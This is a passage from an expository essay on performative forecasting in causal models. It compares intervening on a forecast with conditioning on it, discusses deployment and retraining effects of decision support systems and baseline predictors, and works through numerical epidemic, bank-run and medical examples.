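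*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a model of pure confounding, in which a random variable U determines two others by X := U and Y := U. Let X be an agency's forecast probability of many infections in a given winter, and let Y be 1 if they occur and 0 if not. Let U be 1 in cold winters and 0 in mild ones, with each equally likely, and suppose that cold winters always bring many infections and mild ones never do. The agency then publishes 1 in cold winters and 0 in mild ones, and is right every time. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) is 0.5 for every x, because setting the forecast doesn't change the weather. By the basic definition, 0.5 would be the only correct forecast, so the agency's forecast would count as wrong every winter.

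The intervention has cut the link between the forecast and the information behind it. An admissible model has no such link, so the problem doesn't arise. This restriction is severe if we take it literally, since any serious forecaster looks at data that bear on the outcome. The basic case is more useful as a description of a single season after the agency has seen its data, when the probabilities already reflect everything it knows. The 0.8 and 0.25 in the epidemic example would then be this season's probabilities, and next season's might differ.

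### What the do-operator contributes

In an admissible model, P(Y | F) and P(Y | do(F)) are equal for any forecast that the agency issues with positive probability. Since we have already excluded confounding, a reader may fairly ask what the do-operator is for.

The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | F = f) isn't always defined. It is the ratio P(Y = 1, F = f)/P(F = f), so it requires a probability distribution over forecasts, and it is 0/0 for any forecast that the agency never issues. Suppose the agency always publishes 0.516, the correct forecast under the gradual policy. Then P(Y = 1 | F = 0.8) has no value, but we need a value at 0.8 to say that this forecast would have been wrong, or that 0.516 is the only correct one.

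Intervention avoids the problem because it deletes the equation for F, whatever that equation was. In Pearl's terms, which *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (2025) restates, each value of F has its own "submodel", including values that F never takes without intervention. The gradual-policy model would give 0.36 for do(F = 0.8) whether the agency chose its forecast by simulation, by committee or at random. Having a submodel for every value is also convenient for studying payment rules, since a forecaster choosing what to report has to compare the consequences of all the available reports, including those he will reject.

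Even when the agency varies its forecasts, the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes may not determine P(Y = 1 | F = f) at every f. If the agency draws its forecast from a continuous range, each exact number has probability zero, and the conditional probabilities are determined only up to a set of forecasts with total probability zero. We could, for example, change the value at f = 0.516 alone without contradicting the joint distribution. If a forecast counted as correct when f = P(Y = 1 | F = f), such a change could make it correct or incorrect. The equations for A and Y avoid this problem because they determine the probability of Y = 1 when the forecast is set to any given f.

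The consequence that a model defines for a forecast may still be wrong. The model gives 0.36 for a forecast of 0.8 because the modeller assumed how officials would react to that forecast. If officials actually dismiss any forecast above 0.7 as scaremongering, 0.36 is wrong, and no amount of data from seasons with a forecast of 0.516 will reveal the error.

### The definition does not create a causal loop

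The equation F = P_M(Y | do(F)) is a test that we apply from outside the model, not part of the model itself, so it has an ordinary equals sign instead of ":=". We pick a candidate f, run the model with F := f, and compare the resulting probability with f. Although the forecast appears on both sides of the equation, the model has no causal loop, because each run goes from F to A to Y and ends at Y.

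A true loop would also have to connect variables in the model. A structural equation for F could contain the value of Y in a given season, which is 0 or 1, but the right-hand side of the definition is a probability over all the seasons that the model could produce under the intervention. An agency can calculate this probability from the equations before the season begins. If it then always publishes the correct forecast, the equation for F is F := 0.516, a constant, so there is still no arrow into F.

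Some causal models have loops. Bongers and colleagues give the example of prices, which both affect and depend on supply and demand. They point out that the underlying processes have no loops over time, but that loops can arise when a model describes only the equilibrium these processes reach. A live traffic map is similar if drivers respond to the congestion it shows and the map constantly updates to match the roads.

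If a causal model has loops, its equations may have many solutions or none. Bongers and colleagues consider a model with two equations, X₁ := X₂ and X₂ := X₁. Any distribution in which the two variables are equal satisfies it. Changing the first equation to X₁ := X₂ + 1 leaves no solution. A model without loops always has a unique solution, and it still has one after any intervention, because intervening only removes arrows. P_M(Y | do(F)) therefore always exists in such a model.

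The difference becomes clear if we add a real loop to the gradual-policy model. Imagine that the agency can somehow foresee the outcome of each season and publishes it, so that F := Y. The equations for A and Y stay the same. A forecast of 0 now means no restrictions, and a forecast of 1 means certain restrictions. What happens depends on the noise term U_Y:

- If U_Y is below 0.25, there are many infections with or without restrictions, and the agency publishes 1.
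- If U_Y is 0.8 or above, there are few infections either way, and the agency publishes 0.
- If U_Y is in between, publishing 0 leads to many infections and publishing 1 leads to few, so the equations contradict each other.

The contradiction occurs for 55% of the values of U_Y. Bongers and colleagues prove that a model has a solution only if its equations can be solved for almost every value of the noise, so this model has no solution. Yet with the same equations for A and Y, the agency without foresight has a correct forecast of 0.516. It is much harder for a forecast to equal the outcome in every season than to equal the outcome's probability.

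A model with loops and no solution doesn't describe any possible population. But when F = P_M(Y | do(F)) has no solution, as under the sharp policy, the model still specifies exactly what happens after each forecast, although no forecast can be accurate.

### With two variables, the graph adds no constraint

Every model in the class defines a response function, since P_M(Y | do(F)) assigns a distribution of outcomes to each forecast. If every response function also comes from some model in the class, then the graph F → Y does not restrict which response functions are possible.

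For a yes/no outcome this is easy to prove. Let R be any response function, so that R(f) is the probability of the outcome after the forecast f. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of F, and define

Y := 1 if U < R(F), otherwise 0.

After the intervention F := f, the outcome occurs exactly when U < R(f), which has probability R(f). With the relevant function in place of R, this equation covers the sharp policy, the bank run with its three correct forecasts and the election with its underdog effect.

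The same idea works for a numerical outcome, such as the number of infections. Let G_f(y) be the probability, under the response function, that the outcome is at most y after the forecast f. Set Y to the smallest y for which G_F(y) is at least U. Then Y ≤ y exactly when U ≤ G_F(y), so after do(F = f) the probability that Y ≤ y is G_f(y). Bongers and colleagues restrict the variables in their models to standard measurable spaces, which include finite sets, the real numbers and vectors of real numbers. One can code the elements of any such space as real numbers without losing information, so the construction also covers these outcomes.

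The proof assumes that R is measurable, meaning that the probability of any given event varies with the forecast in a way that lets us calculate averages. R can still have jumps. Nobody would propose a non-measurable function as a description of how the public reacts to forecasts.

A causal Bayesian network with the graph F → Y consists of a distribution over forecasts and a distribution of Y for each forecast. Intervening on F discards the distribution over forecasts and leaves the distribution of Y for each forecast. This is already the response function, so we don't need a separate construction.

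Machine-learning researchers have arrived at much the same equation without starting from a graph. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a special case called outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. They generate the outcome from the features, the prediction and an unobserved noise term. The parameters of the prediction rule affect a person only through that person's own prediction. For people with identical features, the equation is again Y := g(F, U).

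Many equations produce the same response function. Bongers and colleagues give an example with two fair coins, each valued +1 or −1. In one model the second variable is the product of both coins, and in the other it is the second coin alone. The first variable affects the second in only one of the models, but every intervention gives the same probabilities in both. A forecast could work like this if a high forecast led to few infections in the city and many in the countryside in half of all seasons, and did the opposite in the rest. The forecast would then affect the city's outcome every season without changing the city's probability of many infections. The graph would contain the arrow F → Y, but the forecast would not be performative in the sense used here.

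The graph F → Y removes the ambiguity in Oesterheld and colleagues' f(p), because P(Y | do(F)) can only describe what a forecast causes. The graph also makes explicit the assumption that the forecast F and the outcome Y have no common cause. Past forecasts and outcomes alone can't refute this assumption, because any joint distribution of F and Y is compatible with F → Y. An economist in 1954 could have conveyed everything in this two-variable graph by writing down a response function and saying that it was causal.

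### What a third variable adds

The situation changes when we include the officials' decision A and claim that the forecast affects infections only through it. Let π(f) be the probability of restrictions after the forecast f, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the outcome without and with restrictions. If A and Y have no common cause, the chain F → A → Y implies that

P(Y | do(F = f)) = (1 − π(f)) P₀ + π(f) P₁.

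Every forecast therefore leads to a mixture of the same two distributions. With the epidemic numbers, the probability of many infections is between 0.25 and 0.8 whatever policy the officials follow, so a forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 must be wrong. A forecast of 0.3 is correct only if officials respond to it with restrictions about 91% of the time, because π(0.3) would have to be 0.5/0.55.

If the outcome has three levels (few, moderate or many infections), the chain restricts how the outcome distribution can respond to forecasts, even when P₀ and P₁ are unknown. The possible distributions form a triangle, and an unrestricted response function could map a forecast to any point in it. Under the chain, every forecast must map to a point on the line segment between P₀ and P₁. If experiments found three forecasts whose outcome distributions did not lie on one line, the chain would be wrong.

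Separate equations also let the agency use knowledge from different sources. It can estimate the effect of restrictions from countries where nobody published a forecast, and learn about the officials' policy from their past decisions. When the policy changes from sharp to gradual, the agency replaces the equation for A and keeps the equation for Y. This works only if the new policy doesn't change the effect of restrictions. If people obey unpredictable restrictions less willingly than predictable ones, the 0.25 has to change as well.

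The court ruling against restrictions is now the intervention do(A = 0), and it changes the result only in the country where the path from forecast to infections runs through A. The response function couldn't distinguish this country from the one where forecasts frightened people into staying at home, because it leaves out A. By the theorem of Bongers and colleagues, removing variables preserves the effects of interventions on those that remain, but an intervention on A can't be expressed once A is removed.

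These gains come from the arrow that is missing, the direct one from F to Y. If we add that arrow to the chain, each forecast can have its own pair of outcome distributions, and the three-variable graph is again compatible with any response function. Leaving it out is therefore a substantive claim, and it can be a costly mistake. Suppose that officials follow the gradual policy, but that without restrictions a high forecast also persuades some people to stay at home, so that the probability of many infections is 0.8 − 0.3f instead of 0.8. The induced probability is then

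0.25f + (1 − f)(0.8 − 0.3f) = 0.8 − 0.85f + 0.3f²,

and the correct forecast is about 0.468. An agency that trusts the chain will publish 0.516, and the true probability will be about 0.441. An agency that had somehow measured the response function directly, with no graph at all, would have published the right number.

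## Intervening on the forecasting rule or on its release

A health agency bases its forecast on hospital admissions or weather data, so a realistic causal graph has an arrow from these features X to the forecast F. The intervention do(F) deletes this arrow, so it describes a forecaster who ignores the evidence. To keep the arrow, we can intervene on the rule that turns X into F. We can also leave the forecast as it is and intervene on whether the agency publishes it.

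### Fixing the rule instead of the number

Let's add the weather to the epidemic example. Winters are cold or mild with equal probability, and the agency knows which before it publishes. Officials follow the gradual policy, so they impose restrictions with a probability equal to the forecast f. In a cold winter, the probability of many infections is 0.9 without restrictions and 0.3 with them, so a forecast f makes the overall probability 0.9 − 0.6f. In a mild winter, the probability is 0.5 without restrictions and 0.1 with them, so a forecast f makes it 0.5 − 0.4f overall.

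Under do(F = f), the agency publishes f every winter. The probability of many infections is then 0.7 − 0.5f, the average of the two expressions, so the only correct forecast by the basic definition is 0.467. This forecast would be right on average over many winters, but too low in cold ones and too high in mild ones.

| Winter | Probability of many infections if the agency always publishes 0.467 | Forecast that equals the probability it leads to |
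|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.62 | 0.563 |
| Mild | 0.313 | 0.357 |

In an appendix to their 2025 paper on conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening on the parameters θ of the forecasting rule. A rule gives a forecast F_θ(Y | X = x) for each value x of the features. In the example, θ is just a pair of numbers, one for cold winters and one for mild ones. The intervention do(θ) fixes the rule, which then turns evidence into forecasts as usual. The parameter θ is correct if

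F_θ(Y | X = x) = P_M(Y | X = x, do(θ))

for almost every x, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. This definition combines an intervention on the rule with ordinary conditioning on the evidence. The rule that publishes 0.563 in cold winters and 0.357 in mild ones is correct, and the rule that always publishes 0.467 is not.

Under this definition, the forecasts of the agency from the previous section also count as correct. That agency was right every winter, but all its forecasts were wrong under the basic definition. Intervening with do(θ) keeps the link between the forecast and the weather, so P(Y = 1 | X = cold, do(θ)) is 1, as published.

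Whether a forecast is correct now depends on what we include in X. If the agency has no weather data, it can't distinguish one winter from another, and 0.467 is the correct forecast given what it knows.

The features don't have to cause the outcome. Hospital admissions may be an early sign of a bad season without making the season any worse, and the model in the appendix allows X and Y to have hidden common causes. Neither is a problem, because nobody intervenes on X and we only compare forecasts and outcomes among seasons with the same admissions. A forecast that used information outside X would be a problem. If the agency's director phones a few hospitals and then adjusts the number by hand, the forecast and the outcome have a common cause that the model leaves out. The approach therefore suits software, whose inputs we can list, better than it suits human experts.

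### When changing the rule is the same as changing the prediction

In machine learning, a forecast is usually a prediction about one person, written Ŷ instead of F. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a graph with the path X → Ŷ → Y and a direct arrow X → Y. For a loan applicant, X could be income, Ŷ the lender's prediction of the risk of default, and Y whether the applicant defaults. A low income makes default more likely directly, and also indirectly, because the lender charges a higher interest rate when the predicted risk is high. The paper also gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price predictions affect what houses sell for.

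Let g(x, ŷ) be the average outcome among people with features x who receive the prediction ŷ. Suppose that for applicants with a certain income g is 0.1 + 0.5ŷ. The lender's old rule gives these applicants a predicted risk of 0.3, and 25% of them default. A new rule gives them 0.2, and 20% default. The lender would have got the same result by keeping the old rule and overwriting the prediction with 0.2 for these applicants. In symbols,

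E[Y | X = x, do(f = f_new)] = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = f_new(x))],

where f is the prediction rule and f_new its replacement.

This equality means that the error in the winter example came from averaging over cold and mild winters before looking for a correct forecast, not from using do(F). The expression 0.9 − 0.6f is P(Y = 1 | X = cold, do(F = f)), which gives the right answer for cold winters. If the equality holds, we can find the correct rule by solving a separate fixed-point problem for each x. All the results about response functions then apply within each group, so one group may have a unique correct forecast while another has several or none.

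The graph of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues implies the equality, but it leaves out some ways in which rules affect people, such as by changing their features. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe families who learn that a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a student will do, and buy books in response. Imagine 100 families with one child each, of which 40 own many books. In those 40 families, 32 children (80%) do well at school, compared with 24 (40%) in the other 60. The rule predicts 80% for homes with many books. Then 20 of the other 60 families, in which 8 children do well, buy books that nobody reads. Now 60 homes have many books, and 40 of the children in them (67%) do well.

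The 80% prediction is now wrong, although no child's result has changed. Overwriting one child's prediction would not have caused this, because it would give other families no reason to buy books. The definition with do(θ) still makes sense here, since P(Y | X = x, do(θ)) describes whichever families have many books once the rule is in use. The prediction-level definition doesn't, because it describes the families who had many books before.

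People may also react to the rule itself. Suppose an agency's old rule almost never gave a number above 0.6, and its new one often does. Officials who treated 0.6 as an alarm may stop doing so. The same published number then has a different effect under the new rule, so the graph needs an arrow from θ to the officials' decision that bypasses the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that researchers could add the relevant property of the rule as a variable, such as the weight it gives to a feature people can manipulate. To do this, researchers need to know which property people respond to.

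The equality also fails if one person's prediction affects another person's outcome. Suppose a navigation service predicts the fastest way home from a concert. If it recommends an empty country road to one driver, that driver gets home early, but if it adopts a rule that sends everyone that way, they all end up in a traffic jam. Experiments that change one prediction at a time can therefore be badly misleading about the effect of a new rule. An epidemic agency that publishes one number per season has a similar problem across time. Officials who remember last year's false alarm may ignore this year's warning, so the effect of a forecast depends on earlier ones.

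Intervening on the rule is the safer choice in all of these cases, because companies and agencies actually replace rules. But each θ may then have effects of its own, whereas intervening on the prediction lets us predict the effect of a new rule from the effects of individual predicted values.

### A switch for releasing the forecast

In the models so far, someone always sees the forecast, so we can compare different rules but can't say what would have happened if the agency had kept its forecast private. To address this, *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) adds a release indicator D, which is 1 if the people who can act on the prediction see it and 0 if they don't. This D is unrelated to the distribution map D(θ). A decision support system is software that gives predictions to someone making a decision, such as a doctor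 choosing a treatment.

Their model has three equations:

- X := f_X(E_X, E_XY)
- Ŷ := f_Ŷ(X, Θ)
- Y := f_Y,0(X, E_XY, E_Y) if D = 0, and f_Y,1(X, Ŷ, E_XY, E_Y) if D = 1

The E terms are independent noise. E_XY appears in the equations for both X and Y, so it represents their hidden common causes. Θ is the variable whose value θ determines the rule. If D = 0, the equation for Y doesn't contain Ŷ. The software may still calculate a prediction, but the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, so neither does the choice of rule.

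D and Θ have no equations or probability distributions. Boeken and colleagues call such variables input nodes and draw them as squares. The model gives a distribution of X, Ŷ and Y for every combination of D and Θ, but no probability that a hospital will switch the system on, which is reasonable because the hospital decides that. The hospital chooses D and Θ before each round of data, or epoch, and may base its choice on data from earlier epochs. But D and Θ must not have a common cause with the current epoch's patients, so the model doesn't fit a doctor who consults the software only for patients who look especially ill.

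A larger model can include the doctor's decision, the treatment and many other variables, but it must meet three conditions. First, its latent projection onto X, Ŷ, Y, D and Θ must contain no edges besides X → Ŷ, Θ → Ŷ, X → Y, X ↔ Y, Ŷ → Y and D → Y. Second, only X and Θ may directly affect the prediction. Third, D must directly affect the same variables as the prediction does. If only the doctor's treatment A responds to the prediction, the arrows are Ŷ → A and D → A. A hospital that hires more nurses in the week it installs the software breaks the third condition, because the hiring responds to the installation and not to any prediction.

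The response function can't be used to compare publishing a forecast with publishing nothing, but adding the release indicator D makes this comparison possible. For example, Harel's scientist made a prediction about newspaper reports, and the prediction itself added to their number. The effect of releasing it is the difference between the expected number of reports under do(D = 1) and do(D = 0).

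### The effects of release and of retraining

Boeken and colleagues define the deployment effect of a rule θ as

τ(θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)],

the average outcome with the system switched on minus the average outcome with it switched off. If Y is a bad outcome such as death, a negative τ is good news. The retraining effect compares a new rule θ′ with the current rule θ:

ρ(θ′, θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ′)] − E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)].

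It follows that ρ(θ′, θ) = τ(θ′) − τ(θ). A retrained rule can therefore be worse than its predecessor and still be better than no system.

In the original epidemic example, officials act only on forecasts above 0.5. If they would do nothing without a forecast, publishing 0.8 has a deployment effect of 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55, and publishing 0.5 has no effect. If the agency switches from 0.8 to 0.25 because only a quarter of past seasons had many infections, the retraining effect is +0.55.

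Neither definition involves accuracy, and people using an accurate system can still make mistakes that worsen the outcome. It would therefore be useful for hospitals to measure τ routinely. Boeken and colleagues cite a review by Eric Wu and colleagues of medical AI devices that the US regulator approved between 2015 and 2020. Hardly any evaluations of these devices took place after deployment. Since τ and ρ are averages, they can also hide opposite effects. If a system lowers the risk by 0.2 for half of the patients and raises it by 0.2 for the other half, τ is zero. To detect this, we would have to compare the two expectations within groups of patients with the same X.

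### Three epochs of a warning system

A simulated example in the same paper shows how retraining can undo the benefits of a good system. Each person has a feature X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the risk of a bad outcome (Y = 1) rises with X, crossing 1/2 at X = 1/2. If someone's predicted risk is 1/2 or more, an agent takes an action that reduces their true risk to zero.

In epoch 1 nobody sees any predictions, and the average outcome is about 1/2. The developers fit a rule to these data and release it in epoch 2. The rule correctly identifies the people with X above 1/2 as high-risk, the agent acts, and the paper reports that the average outcome falls to about 1/33. The developers then retrain the rule on the data from epoch 2, in which nobody with X above 1/2 had a bad outcome. The new rule therefore predicts that these people are safe. In epoch 3 the agent leaves them alone, and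 the average outcome goes back up, to 1/2 according to the conference poster by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij.

| Epoch | Rule in use | Does the agent act for X above 1/2? | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none released | no | about 1/2 |
| 2 | fitted to epoch 1 | yes | about 1/33 |
| 3 | fitted to epoch 2 | no | about 1/2 |

Boeken and colleagues estimate a deployment effect of about −0.47 for the rule of epoch 2 and a retraining effect of about +0.47 for the rule of epoch 3. The figure of 1/33 doesn't match their printed risk formula, 1/(1 + e^(−(X − 1/2))). That curve rises only from 0.38 to 0.62 and would give an average of about 0.22 in epoch 2. A result of 1/33 requires a much steeper curve, with X − 1/2 multiplied by about 23. The pattern is the same with either curve.

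If the developers continued in this way, the cycle would never end. In epoch 3 nobody receives the action, so the data look like those of epoch 1, and retraining restores the rule of epoch 2. The average outcome would alternate between the high and the low value, and half of the population would be protected only in every other epoch.

The definition of correctness for each x explains why. For someone with X below 1/2, the rule of epoch 2 is correct, because the agent does nothing and the true risk equals the prediction. For someone with X above 1/2, no prediction is correct, because the agent's threshold creates the same kind of jump as the officials' threshold in the epidemic example. So no rule is correct for the whole population, whatever data the developers collect.

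### Reflexive predictions

The philosopher of science Roger Buck made a similar comparison in 1963. He called a prediction reflexive if, roughly, disseminating it differently would have changed whether it came true. His full definition adds conditions about what people believe and do. In his standard example, an agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the prediction and use their land for something else, so the oversupply doesn't happen, and the price may even rise a little.

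In the release model, the economist's prediction is reflexive if the equations for D = 0 and D = 1 give different outcomes in that year and only one of them matches the prediction. Reflexivity therefore concerns a single case, whereas τ is an average over many, so predictions can be reflexive even when the average effect is zero. For example, if publication turns a glut into a shortage in half of all years and a shortage into a glut in the rest, every prediction of a glut or a shortage is reflexive, but publication has no effect on how often gluts occur. Applying Buck's definition therefore requires structural equations, while the distribution of outcomes for each value of D is enough to calculate the deployment effect.

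Buck also relied on an idea of what is normal. *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (Grünbaum, 1963) agrees with him that classifying a prediction as reflexive presupposes a tacit distinction between the normal conditions for making it and abnormal or "perturbed" ones. The release model has no such distinction, because we can treat either D = 0 or D = 1 as the starting point. This seems like an improvement for forecasts that people have relied on for decades. A traffic service normally broadcasts its forecast, for example, so it may be more informative to ask what would happen if it stopped.

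The philosophical account is richer in one respect, because George Romanos, who revised Buck's definition in 1973, considered how a prediction is formulated and spread. A front-page headline and a rumour can carry the same prediction but have different effects. The indicator D has only two values, so it does not distinguish between them. A modeller can give D more values, such as "private memo", "press release" and "televised warning", but must then specify which two the deployment effect compares.

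Buck and the economists Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed about an infinite regress, in which a forecaster adjusts a public prediction to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted prediction, and the forecaster has to adjust it again. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) answered that Buck had misunderstood their theorem about correct public predictions. Naive retraining carries out the regress one epoch at a time. The successive forecasts converge to 58.3% in the election example, but they never settle for people with X above 1/2 in the three-epoch example. If a correct public prediction exists, it makes the regress unnecessary.

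### Should a forecast describe the world with or without its release?

The rule of epoch 2 told people with X above 1/2 that they were at high risk, and none of them had a bad outcome. By the standard of correctness used so far, these forecasts were badly wrong. Boeken and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard for a warning, whose whole purpose is to prevent what it predicts. They propose a different target for such systems, the baseline predictor

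E[Y | X, do(D = 0)],

which is the risk for someone with features X if nobody sees a prediction. Under this standard the rule of epoch 2 was right and the rule of epoch 3 was wrong. They call the difference between E[Y | X, do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] and the baseline "performative bias". It is a bias only for someone who wants to know the baseline. Someone who wants to know what will happen after the release should fit the rule to exactly these "biased" data, if a correct forecast exists.

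An advantage of the baseline is that it always exists and is unique. It is an ordinary conditional expectation in a world where the forecast has no effect, so finding it doesn't involve a fixed point. The epidemic agency has no correct forecast under the original policy, but its baseline forecast is 0.8. The baseline also doesn't change when the developers release a new rule. Boeken and colleagues therefore call the baseline predictor performatively stable, meaning that their corrected form of retraining leaves it unchanged. It isn't stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, because on the data from epoch 2, a rule that predicts zero risk for everyone with X above 1/2 has a lower error than the baseline predictor.

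Another argument for publishing the baseline risk is that it can lead to better decisions. Suppose that a doctor can perform an operation after which the patient's risk of death is 10%. She operates exactly when the forecast exceeds 10%, and never without a forecast. If the hospital publishes the baseline risk, she operates on a patient who would otherwise face a risk of 30% and does not operate on one who would face a risk of 5%. Both decisions minimise the patient's risk of death, and she performs no unnecessary operations. Boeken and colleagues prove that the baseline predictor has this property whenever the agent knows the risk ε(x) that remains after the action for each type of patient and uses it as the threshold.

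Their result doesn't single out the baseline, because a forecast of 50% for the first patient would lead to the same operation. The case for the baseline is stronger if the operation has other drawbacks, such as pain or expense, because the doctor then has to weigh them against the reduction in risk. For the first patient, that reduction is 20 percentage points. She can work this out from the baseline forecast of 30%, but from a forecast of 50% she would infer a reduction of 40 points. The correct forecast, if there is one, may be no use to her, because it gives the risk that remains after her decision and so depends on a prediction of what she will do.

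Accurate forecasts can also do harm. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, and Boeken and colleagues take it as a reason to consider the correctness of a forecast separately from the desirability of the outcome. Suppose 50% of a group of patients survive with surgery and 10% without, and surgeons operate only if the predicted chance of survival is at least 30%. If the software predicts 10%, the surgeons don't operate and 10% survive. If it predicts 50%, they operate and 50% survive. Both predictions are accurate, so comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal that predicting 10% leads to 40 more deaths per 100 patients. The deployment effect would reveal this if surgeons operated on all of these patients before the hospital installed the software, because predicting 10% would then reduce survival by 40 percentage points. The baseline forecast in that case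 is 50%, which is the harmless prediction.

Grünbaum credits Buck with showing how social scientists testing a theory can deal with "spurious disconfirmation", in which a prediction fails only because people reacted to it. The price of wheat did not fall as the economist forecast, but the economist may have been entirely right about supply and demand. The theory predicted the price without publication and did not cover how people would react to the published forecast.

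But many readers of a forecast can't prevent the outcome it predicts. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know what will happen once officials have reacted to the forecast. Under the original gradual policy, with no weather in the model, the probability of many infections is only 0.36 after a baseline forecast of 0.8. If the manager relies on the 0.8, she will prepare far too many beds. The correct forecast of 0.516 would be more useful to her.

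Forecasters are also hard to hold to account for baseline forecasts. If an agency warns of an 80% risk every year, and many infections occur in 36% of years, it may have prevented a great deal or it may have exaggerated the risk. Nobody can tell which from records of forecasts and outcomes, whereas anyone can check a forecast of what will happen after the release. To address this for AI systems that answer questions, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed leaving the answer unread with some probability and scoring the system only in those cases, when D = 0. The system then has no incentive to influence the outcome through its answer, and its best answer is the baseline forecast.

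Publishing the baseline also does not always lead to a better outcome than publishing a correct forecast. Suppose a bank is in trouble and the probability of a run is 70% without any newspaper report. By the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues, publishing 70% leads to a probability of 71.8%, while publishing 10% leads to exactly 10%. The correct forecast of 10% therefore usually saves the bank, whereas the warning of 70% does not. Warnings work best when their readers can reduce the risk, but depositors who read that a bank run is likely increase it.

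The most serious difficulty with the baseline is that people may act without a forecast. E[Y | X, do(D = 0)] is the risk if nobody sees the prediction, not the risk if nobody does anything. The Imperial College figure for Britain in March 2020 was the risk if nobody did anything, since it was for a country without social distancing. If the team had kept its report private, the government might still have imposed restrictions a little later because of other evidence, and a baseline forecast would have had to account for that possibility.

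In medicine this difference can be dangerous. Boeken and colleagues took inspiration for their three-epoch example from a 2015 study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which high-risk patients had received effective treatment and therefore looked safer in the data than they were. But those doctors had acted on their own judgement rather than a deployed model's advice, so the baseline predictor would contain the same distortion. Suppose that a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without intensive treatment and a 5% risk with it, and that doctors always give it to them, so their baseline risk is 5%. If a hospital then uses the forecast to send home everyone with a risk below 10%, these patients lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and 40% of them die. The proof that the baseline predictor is optimal excludes this case, because it assumes that nobody takes the action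 unless the system is switched on. A hospital therefore has to find out what its doctors were already doing before it publishes a baseline forecast.

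## Whether to intervene on the forecast or to condition on it

An agency with a long record of forecasts could skip the causal model and look up how often each number it published was followed by many infections. These frequencies estimate P(Y | F), the probability of the outcome in seasons when the agency issues F in its usual way. The definition of a correct forecast instead uses P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the outcome if someone sets the forecast to F regardless of what the season is like. A forecaster has some reason to consult each. Calibration depends on P(Y | F), since a forecaster is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | F = f) = f, so that it rains on 90% of the days with a forecast of 90%. But someone deciding which number to publish wants to know P(Y | do(F)), because it takes into account the effect of publishing that number.

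### A good forecast that looks wrong

The interventional and conditional probabilities can differ even if the forecast has no effect on the outcome Y. Let X be 1 or 0 with equal probability. The forecaster sees X and reports 0.9 if X is 1 and 0.1 if X is 0. Y occurs with exactly the reported probability, so no forecast based on X could be better.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P(Y = 1 \| F = 0.9) | 0.9 |
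| P(Y = 1 \| do(F = 0.9)) | 0.5 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1, F = 0.9) | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1, do(F = 0.9)) | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1, F = 0.1) | undefined |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1, do(F = 0.1)) | 0.9 |

The 0.5 in the second row is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. It is how often Y would occur if somebody published 0.9 regardless of X. This forecaster never does that, so the 0.5 is useless for testing her.

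Holding X fixed removes the disagreement. Suppose that the forecast depends only on X and perhaps on some noise that has nothing to do with the outcome. Among cases with the same X, forecast and outcome then have no common cause left, and any remaining link between them is the effect of the forecast. So

P(Y | X = x, F = f) = P(Y | X = x, do(F = f))

for every f that the forecaster sometimes issues at x, whether or not the forecast is performative. For this reason Boeken and colleagues define correctness separately for each x once forecasts depend on evidence.

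The last two rows show the only remaining difference. This forecaster never reports 0.1 when X is 1, so only the intervention gives a probability for that case.

A reader who can't see X should condition on the forecast, because he can infer from a report of 0.9 that X is 1. The forecaster has already seen X and learns nothing from her own report, so she only needs to work out what the report will cause.

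### A record that hides the effect

Consulting P(Y | F) can badly mislead a forecaster when her forecasts affect the outcome. In the earlier example of cold and mild winters, publishing a forecast f makes the probability of many infections 0.9 − 0.6f in a cold winter and 0.5 − 0.4f in a mild one. Suppose the agency has always published 0.8 in cold winters and 0.2 in mild ones. The probability of many infections was then 0.42 in both cold winters (0.9 − 0.48) and mild ones (0.5 − 0.08).

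The forecasts have a large effect. Averaged over winters, the probability of a bad season is 0.6 after do(F = 0.2) and 0.3 after do(F = 0.8). The record doesn't show this because the agency published its high forecasts in the winters that were going to be worse anyway, and the two influences cancel exactly. A new analyst who has only the forecasts and outcomes sees that 42% of seasons were bad after either forecast. She concludes that the forecasts have no effect and that 0.42 would be right every year. If the agency published 0.42 every year, the probability would be 0.648 in cold winters and 0.332 in mild ones, or 0.49 overall.

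### Evidence that nobody recorded

Holding X fixed works only if X includes every common cause of the forecast and the outcome. In the non-performative example, suppose the forecaster's director phones some hospitals whenever X is 1. Half the time they report trouble, and the probability of Y is then 0.95. Otherwise it is 0.85. The director changes the forecast from 0.9 to whichever number applies.

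Now P(Y = 1 | X = 1, F = 0.95) is 0.95, while P(Y = 1 | X = 1, do(F = 0.95)) is still 0.9. If we judge the director by the second quantity, both of his forecasts are wrong and only 0.9 is correct, even though his forecasts are better than 0.9. If he kept notes of the phone calls, adding them to X would solve the problem.

If he didn't, we can still compare outcomes with forecasts among cases with the same X and the same F. This comparison is a fair test of his past forecasts, but it doesn't show what would have happened if he had given a different number. If bad outcomes are more common after his higher forecasts, he may have known something that X leaves out, or his forecasts may have been self-fulfilling, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

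### Beliefs that affect their own accuracy

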